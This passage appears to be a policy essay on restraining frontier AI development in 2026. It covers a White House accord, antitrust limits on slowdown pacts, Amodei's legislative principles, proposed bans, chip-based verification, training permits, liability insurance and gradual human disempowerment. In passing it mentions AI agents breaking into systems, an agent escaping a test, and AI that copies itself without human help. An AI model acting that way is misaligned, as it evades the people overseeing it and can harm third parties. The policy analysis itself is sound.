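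Some Republicans want much stricter rules. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit frontier models to the Energy Department before release. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans both want to regulate AI* (2026) warns that the department could even nationalise a model it thought too dangerous, and that this would discourage anyone from building better ones.

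In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year". In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce light rules that deal with the main dangers without holding back innovation.

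### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies on companies' promises. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump told federal officials that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

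Each company promised four layers of checks. It would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team would make sure this monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it independently, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and see that managers fixed any problems. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

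Officials met the companies again on 3 December and published some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these deadlines.

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce how they will set up their internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

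These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the accord carries no penalty. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its auditors and may influence how they test. Similar audits in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had little measurable effect.

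The accord also does not limit the speed of AI development, so a company could meet every deadline while training larger models as fast as it can buy chips. Google signed in September and released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Better controls might still delay a model that failed its tests, and an outside auditor could give a cautious engineer more influence inside the company. A federal task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

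### Why a slowdown pact can look like a cartel

Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and such meetings can draw scrutiny under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more, and courts will usually condemn the agreement whatever the bakers' motives. An agreement among AI companies to improve their models more slowly could have a similar effect, because subscribers would get less for their money. The law may therefore forbid the companies to agree to slow down, even though each is free to do so on its own.

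On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs, who hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide, say the companies reached an agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace and the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed his proposals. They also cite the employees' July statement as an early sign of coordination.

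The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing its own work for safety. If four companies set a common standard, none can lose customers to a rival with a safer product, and none has to defend its own choices. The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make AI more dangerous.

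In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing equipment to reduce smog. The companies settled without admitting they had broken the law. If the accusation was right, an agreement that looked like cooperation on clean air let every carmaker delay spending on it. AI companies that agreed on a safety standard might likewise choose one weak enough for the least careful of them to accept.

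To win, the AI subscribers have to prove that the companies had an agreement. Competitors don't break the law merely by doing the same thing at the same time, and a public statement of support isn't necessarily a promise. The companies' later behaviour helps their defence. A disciplined cartel would restrict output together, but OpenAI and Anthropic delayed different work at different times, and Google kept releasing models. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That decision did not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

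If the subscribers prove an agreement, the companies may not be able to excuse it by saying it made people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that Congress had chosen competition, and that the engineers could not defend their rule by claiming competition itself was harmful.

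Informal encouragement from the government may not protect AI companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s major oil companies bought up surplus petrol to stop prices from collapsing, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for getting permission and the companies had not followed it. For the same reason, a president's signature on a voluntary accord might not protect the companies that join it.

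### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei foresaw this difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would be writing the rules for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

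Antitrust officials from both parties were also sceptical of an exemption. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq collects their replies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the combination could protect the leading companies from new competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited companies with specific concerns to discuss them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of that division, said that real cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it. Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one.

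Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical details of cyberattacks, such as the signature of a malicious program, as long as they didn't also discuss prices, output or business plans. In 2015 Congress passed a law with a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing such details. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act would have extended that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

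AI companies could use similar guidance to warn one another about a trick that defeats a model's safeguards or an agent that has escaped from a test. It would help much less with pacing development, because companies that discuss how much computing power to use next year or when to release a model are discussing output and business plans, which the 2014 statement did not cover. Guidance also describes only what the agencies would do, so subscribers and state governments could still sue. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages.

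A speed limit set by Congress would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with one another. Antitrust law also lets them ask Congress together for such a law, and the subscribers suing them say they don't object to that.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By 30 November he was proposing five principles for an AI law. The progressive news site Common Dreams and the Turkish report *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, yapay zeka mevzuatı için 5 ilke* describe them.

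| Principle | What the law would do |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the dangers whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and publish serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have public agencies or approved outsiders test models, with power for the government to block unsafe ones |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to admit them, perhaps on the model of bank supervision |
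| Speed limit on self-improvement | Make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a new model helps to build its successors |
| Pacing | Stop companies from going past set levels of capability until their safeguards are good enough |

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away. The waiting period would also give people time to study a new model before relying on its work.

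Suppose a successor takes 120 days to build with the old model's help, and a new model would make the work 1.5 times as fast. Without a waiting period, the company finishes in 80 days. With a 60-day wait, it does half the work at the old speed and the rest in 40 days, so it takes 100 days. With a 90-day wait, it takes 110 days. If the new model made the work five times as fast, the company would finish in 24 days without a rule, 72 with a 60-day wait and 96 with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore holds a company back more as AI becomes more useful for research, which is when Amodei most wants the delay.

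The waiting period would not stop the acceleration entirely, because companies could use each new model once the wait ended. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety group CivAI, says progress could still speed up dramatically under Amodei's plan. Amodei would let regulators extend the wait, but they would have to notice the acceleration in time and be willing to act. Inspectors would also have to tell whether a model was being used for safety research or to build its successor, even though the same engineer may use it for both in one afternoon.

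Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used for his timings, have a deeper objection. They argue that scientists don't know how to reliably predict how dangerous a model will become, so a regulator judging models one at a time may approve one that should never have been built. Companies would then continue as before, with official approval.

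### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Sanders argued that slowing down would not be enough, comparing it to easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff.

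Under a ban, unlike pacing, regulators would not have to decide each month how much progress is safe, and no American company would lose its place to another by obeying. But regulators would still have to decide when a system had surpassed people, since today's models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. If the limit is vague, companies will work right up to it. The ban will also come too late if officials can recognise such a system only after someone has built it. The pause would help by stopping advanced work before it reached the limit.

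Amodei's worry that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first matters less if other countries would join the ban or are far behind. He also thinks that companies can build AI safely and that its benefits are too great to give up. Supporters of a ban dispute the safety claim most strongly.

### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has supporters outside the government. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that regulation only firms with large legal teams can follow would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a polemic against AI regulation, compares the companies with the big Chicago meatpackers of 1906. Those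 meatpackers already supported federal inspection because it helped them export, and they persuaded Congress to have taxpayers fund it, while smaller packers had to meet the same requirements.

The details of the AI rules weaken this comparison. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would cover only those training very large models, so a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would avoid most of the compliance costs. A newcomer would face the full rules only as it approached the frontier. A waiting period could hurt the leaders most if it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day trial does, because a company a few months behind could still use its new models immediately.

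AI companies could also capture the rules by weakening them. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic has lobbied for only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. He says the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. He understands Anthropic's position to be that supporting the draft was a mistake, but he doesn't believe it.

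The October draft is better evidence about Anthropic's influence than the essay or the complaints about it, because it was an attempt to shape a law. As a test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. If the company backed a bill that reduced its lead, both Sacks's and Bullock's charges would look weaker.

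### Relying on the laws that already exist

Khan thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous products. Relying on them has some advantages. Congress does not have to agree on a new law, and the same rules apply to an AI company as to a toymaker. Courts can order a careless company to pay the people it harms without first deciding which precautions every company must take.

Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that four advocacy groups asked a California court in November to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. They accuse the companies of breaking the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including their computers. Four of the five companies are also being sued for agreeing to slow down.

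A judge may hesitate to halt an industry under a general law on business conduct, especially while Congress is debating AI. Ordinary lawsuits are better suited to smaller accidents, because they usually start after someone has been hurt, and plaintiffs can recover no more than the company is worth.

### Talks between governments

American laws and lawsuits don't bind a laboratory in China. During President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a continuing dialogue on AI with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Axios, while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

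A hotline could stop one country from mistaking another's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It doesn't require either country to slow AI development or let inspectors into its data centres. Britain has called for a global pact, which would bring in more countries but could be anything from a statement of principles to an enforceable limit.

Amodei's September essay, which Huamani and Chan summarise, ranks four possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next is an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. A limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder, and a general slowdown or pause would be hardest.

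Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing AI self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a slowdown to treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, thinks the international cooperation a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggests that governments could instead hold companies responsible for the risks they create and restrict the electricity and water available to data centres, measures a country can take without a treaty.

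## Which conditions for restraint AI development meets

Restraint in fisheries, factories, laboratories and treaties tended to last when seven conditions held, though few cases met all seven. Even the fur seal treaty lacked an enforcer, because no higher authority governed the four countries that signed it.

| Condition | A past case that met it | AI development in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
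| Few competitors | Four countries controlled fur sealing | Mostly met: there are four leading developers, with Meta and several Chinese companies behind them |
| Conduct that outsiders can observe | Nobody could hide a battleship | Half met: large data centres are hard to hide, but software and research are easy to hide |
| A modest prize for breaking ranks | By 1911 few seals were left to catch at sea | Not met: many people expect the winner to gain enormous wealth and power |
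| Harm that shows early and can be reversed | Grass on a crowded pasture thins over several summers and can grow back | Half met: accidents have given early warning, but nobody can recall a copied model |
| An enforcer stronger than the firms | The American nuclear regulator can close a plant | Met within the United States and China if their governments choose to act, but not between them |
| Substitutes or compensation for those who hold back | Poorer members of the Montreal Protocol got money to switch chemicals | Half met: companies could keep selling today's models, but no agreement compensates them for waiting |
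| Enough time | Valencia's farmers have revised their rules for almost six centuries | Not met: companies release new models every few months |

Counting the conditions that AI development meets would be misleading, because one unmet condition can outweigh several met ones. Even if competitors are few and closely watched, they may cheat if the gain is large enough.

### A few leaders and a very large prize

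An agreement to restrain AI development is easier to imagine because few countries and researchers lead the field. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the United States and China dominate both AI and world politics, so a deal between them could bring in their allies. It adds that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed.

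Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, counts a much larger group of participants, including universities, open-source programmers and many governments. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the leading models in early 2025 with far more efficient training. A handful of companies could halt progress at the frontier today, but a lasting halt would also need the cooperation of everyone able to catch up, and that group grows as training gets cheaper.

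The prize for winning the AI race is a harder obstacle to restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers believe the first country to build AI far more capable than people could dominate the world. It also cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts surveyed thought it at least as likely as not that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

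Other analysts expect the winner of an AI race to gain less. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would protect a rival's nuclear weapons even against a very advanced AI, and others expect spies to erase any lead. But a government that overestimates the prize will race as hard as if the prize were really that large. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the two countries may still be in an assurance game, and American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing.

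### Chips as a point of control

A government can find a building full of chips, though it can't see an idea for a better training method. Barnett reports that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A few factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, using memory and manufacturing equipment from a few suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

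For this reason, researchers often compare chips to enriched uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes two limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent to the release of a trained model, which anyone with a copy can use. According to Barnett, a model that took a huge data centre to train can run on a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

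Harm from AI can be hard to reverse even when people notice it early. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave companies a warning while the damage was still limited. But if a company trained a truly dangerous model, deleting it would not reassure anyone, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody has yet found a way to prove that every copy is gone.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Ideally, a device on each chip would show whether the chip was training a new model or running an old one, without revealing anything else. Such a device could solve the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where inspectors learn too much. Engineers have built only early versions, and a hostile government could defeat all of them. If states did not trust the devices, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors check that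 no power was reaching them, but they would lose the income from AI.

Dasdan calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", which is fair for software, but he accepts elsewhere that specialised hardware is easier to detect. Mauricio Baker (2023), in a study Hatz reviews, concludes that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than verifying some nuclear treaties if inspectors focused on chips and the methods were ready in time. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise. These difficulties are a reason to limit computing power rather than capability, even though capability is what makes a model dangerous.

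### Who could enforce a limit

Governments are still stronger than AI companies. An essay on the legal site Just Security, written while the EU's AI Act was a draft, describes a Chinese campaign against technology companies from 2020 to 2023 that cut their value by trillions of dollars. According to the essay, the US and the EU probably wouldn't accept such a loss. Its main criticism is that the companies and countries best placed to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those most interested have little power.

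No authority can enforce a limit on both the United States and China, so each would have to deter the other. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), whose proposal Hatz describes, suggest that rivals could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects if either tried to gain a decisive lead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the doctrine that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. A data centre is easier to sabotage than a hidden missile submarine. But the threat works only if each side can detect a dangerous project in time, and carrying out the sabotage could start a war.

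### What those who hold back would get

A company that stops training more powerful models can still sell the ones it has, so restraint would require giving up less than Dasdan's rating of AI as having no substitutes suggests. Under Barnett's plan, people would lose the benefits of better models, perhaps including new medicines, but could keep using existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

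Countries that restrained AI development might still want something in return. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), another proposal in Hatz's review, would have countries regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits with others and restrict chip supplies to countries that refused to join. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined rewards with trade restrictions.

The side that is behind can still see such a bargain as an attempt to keep it there. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whom Hatz cites, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China might see a freeze on AI the same way while its developers are behind, much as many Japanese officers resented the limits on their navy.

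### How much time there is

Dasdan counts 26 years from the start of the American atomic bomb project in 1942 to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Modern AI methods took off in about 2012, so by that standard governments are not yet late. But Amodei fears serious harm from runaway AI agents within a year, and a pause between states lasts less than two years in Gan's main example.

A shock can speed up politics. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), also in Hatz's review, found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered plans for controlling nuclear weapons that would normally have seemed naive. The Baruch Plan was one of them, and its failure shows that a sense of crisis can lead governments to consider an agreement they never sign.

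### How researchers compare AI with earlier technologies

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none of them matched it as a whole. He suggests choosing a model for each kind of AI. A broad international regime like the nuclear one may suit systems that are dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. Low-risk systems could have rules more like the internet's, which its engineers largely wrote. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he looks to genetic engineering, where much of the governance came from norms shared among researchers.

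In his account, American export limits probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the people officials worried about most could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Some products used deliberately weak encryption to satisfy the rules, which contributed to security flaws that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations. Rules that targeted AI software and ignored the hardware might go wrong in the same ways.

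Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most of these also stress that its methods would fit fast-changing software poorly. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it provides ideas about deterrence, shows what to avoid and makes ambitious plans easier to discuss. Her search excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining nuclear history in some depth, so it probably missed some works by people who think the analogy is a waste of time.

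In the most pessimistic comparison, Dasdan rates AI against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI worse on every one.

| Dimension | Dasdan's rating for AI |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic value | Extreme, both military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Impossible |
| Verification | Unobservable software |
| Cost to reputation | Low, because leading brings prestige |
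| Barriers to entry | Low |
| Substitutes | None |
| Warning time | Years, compared with decades for weapons |
| Overlap of economic and military motives | Complete |

Dasdan's preliminary paper, written with help from AI, makes the case look more one-sided than it is. The ratings for strategic value, civilian use and overlapping motives all rest largely on the same fact, that AI is useful to both armies and businesses. Vermeer also disagrees about barriers to entry, because he thinks AI, like nuclear technology, requires an extremely high level of technology and expertise. Dasdan himself puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars.

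Dasdan supports his argument with the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to using thousands within two years. But how countries act when fighting for survival is a poor guide to how companies and countries act in peacetime. He also predicts that voluntary pauses in AI development will either never happen or quickly collapse. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work in 2026, but the pauses were partial and lasted weeks.

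Katja Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) lists human cloning and geoengineering among the technologies that societies could have pursued but mostly left alone, and Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that such restraint is more common than people assume. It is often hard to tell whether people rejected a technology or didn't find it worth the money. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, but supersonic airliners were also very expensive to run, and ordinary jets were a good substitute. A country that gave up cloning or faster airliners also had little reason to fear a rival that didn't.

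### How governments could lose the option

Even people who don't want to restrain AI today may want governments to be able to do so later. Barnett's August 2026 paper lists 15 ways governments could lose that ability. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to AI development, but he points out that a government would need much the same equipment and information to slow AI development as to stop it.

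The plan he wants to keep possible would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and check that nobody used them for banned training. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Rival states would inspect one another.

Barnett considers five of the 15 developments almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. Better training methods are almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget them. The same group includes the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help. The reversible group includes lobbying by AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and their unwillingness to punish violations. A new government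 could therefore remove some of the obstacles that dominate the news, but the technical ones would remain.

The time available depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. Someone could train it in the same time on 100 chips, which would be far easier to hide, after a little over six years at the slower rate or about 20 months at the faster rate.

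To keep the option open, Barnett recommends that governments take several steps now:

- find out where existing chips are, and require new ones to report their location in order to work
- keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections
- encourage small customers to rent computing power and not buy chips
- pay for research on monitoring devices
- make companies report their capabilities, accidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who speak out
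- exchange information with China about data centres and progress in AI

Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little, but some would concentrate power. Small customers would depend more on a few large cloud companies, and countries that could only rent chips might worry about being cut off in a dispute. Barnett also admits that nobody can say when the option will disappear. That is a reason to act early, but the same argument would have applied in almost any earlier year. The case for acting now is strongest for chips, because each new untracked batch makes it harder to find them all later.

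### A market in training permits

If governments limited computing power, they would have to decide who could use it. They could copy catch shares and give each company a tradable right to part of a fixed total.

Suppose a regulator allows 100 units of frontier training a year and gives two companies permits for 50 units each. Company A could earn $6 billion more with 20 extra units, and Company B would lose $3 billion by giving up 20. If A buys permits for 20 units from B for $4 billion, A gains $2 billion and B gains $1 billion. Total training is still 100 units, and B has been paid to do less of it. To keep A from shutting out B by buying all the permits, the regulator could limit how many one company may hold.

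A fixed cap on computing power would limit AI development less each year, because better training methods let developers do more with the same amount. Fishing caps don't have this problem because a tonne of cod is the same amount of fish every year. The table shows the effect if the same computing power can do three times as much each year as the year before, which is Barnett's slowest estimate.

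| Year | Units allowed under a fixed cap | What they can do, in today's units | Cap needed to stop growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one year | 100 | 300 | 33 |
| After two years | 100 | 900 | 11 |

A regulator that wanted to slow AI development without stopping it might let this total grow by half each year. To do that, it would have to halve the cap every year, or cut it to a fortieth of the previous year's level if methods improved sixtyfold a year. Companies that had paid for permits would fight such cuts.

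Permits would also leave a winner-take-most race in place, so companies would compete harder to use their permits well, much as navies turned to cruisers when a treaty limited battleships. They could run finished models for longer on each problem, which improves results without more training. If the regulator based permits on past use, the companies that had raced hardest would get the most, and every company would have a reason to speed up before the rule began.

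### Liability and compulsory insurance

A government could instead let companies choose their own speed and make them pay for the harm they cause. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost other people $100 billion. It could halve that chance by spending $300 million a year. This would save the public $500 million a year on average, but it would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $100 million, so the developer would rather take the risk.

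Suppose the law requires insurance for the full $100 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be about $1 billion a year, or $500 million if the developer takes the precaution. The precaution would then save the developer more than it costs. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the developer.

Hatz reports that researchers have studied nuclear liability law as a model for AI. Such law often makes the operator responsible, limits what it must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. The limit makes insurance affordable but leaves the public with the largest losses. AI insurers would also have to price accidents that have never happened. Insurance, like any form of liability, is better suited to serious accidents than to extinction.

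It can also be unclear whom to sue when an AI agent causes harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests having agents act through a new kind of legal entity, an "A-corp", with a human owner and its own assets. An injured person could then sue the A-corp, though this would be worthwhile only if the owner had put enough money into it.

### Whether institutions will still need people

Permits, insurance and inspections all assume that governments will keep trying to protect people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they might stop. According to the paper, economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because their work is needed, but this influence is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society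 so far.

A government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. It needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. It also needs most people to pay their taxes and obey the law without close supervision. If AI systems did most of the work, the government could rely on taxes from AI companies instead. If they also ran its surveillance and weapons, fewer people could refuse its orders. Citizens might still vote, but the government would risk less by ignoring them.

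People could lose influence to AI without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country may fear falling behind in the same way. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If wages shrank, people would also lose influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could end up unable to secure even basic necessities without any AI system rebelling. They say that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this.

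Culture might change too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which disputes parts of the argument, agrees that societies have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. Beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs.

Some restraints on AI companies already depend on the companies' need for employees. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had influence because they were hard to replace, and Amodei's "race to the top" relies partly on competition for recruits. A company whose models did most of its research could ignore both pressures.

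### How strong the argument is

Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from states funded largely by oil. Such governments need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of soldiers and powerful families. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and is still one.

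Oil states also show that people can lose political influence without becoming poor. Saudi citizens have free schools and hospitals but cannot vote for their national government. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to claim that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer have much say in decisions.

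States have also protected people they did not need. Britain spent heavily to suppress the slave trade, although the Africans it freed could not vote in Britain, and most rich countries support pensioners who will never work again. But British religious reformers could vote and used their influence to help the Africans, and pensioners use their own votes to protect themselves. If AI replaced nearly all human work, almost everyone would lose influence at once, and no historical case has tested whether states would still protect people then.

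One reply is that people could live on the profits of AI, either by owning shares or by receiving benefits funded by taxes on the use of AI. The token-tax paper recommends that governments pass these taxes while they still have an incentive to do so. But a right to shares or benefits depends on a government that continues to enforce it. People who rely on shares might also own the wrong companies when the economy changes.

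AI could also help people defend themselves. If everyone had a loyal and capable AI adviser, it could warn them that a new law would leave them powerless and help them organise against it. People would then be less likely to lose control by accident. But an adviser would not help someone who saw the danger and still had to hand decisions to AI because every competitor had done so. Companies and governments would also have advisers, and theirs would probably be better.

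*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. Train passengers, for example, choose where to go without driving the train. But passengers can take their money elsewhere if the railway stops serving them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose that kind of power.

*How to Count AIs* responds to a related worry that legal entities for AI agents would hasten the loss of human power. It argues that the money from automation will go somewhere with or without such entities, and that an entity with a human owner at least gives a person some say over that money. But the paper leaves other kinds of disempowerment for politics to address, and Kulveit and colleagues expect politics to weaken too.

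Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that speed up people's loss of power but none that slow it down, so in their account society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because fear of it will be enough to motivate them.

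The American elections of November 2026, in which AI mattered to many voters, partly support him. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Resistance is most likely to succeed while companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, which is another reason to set up any new protections early.
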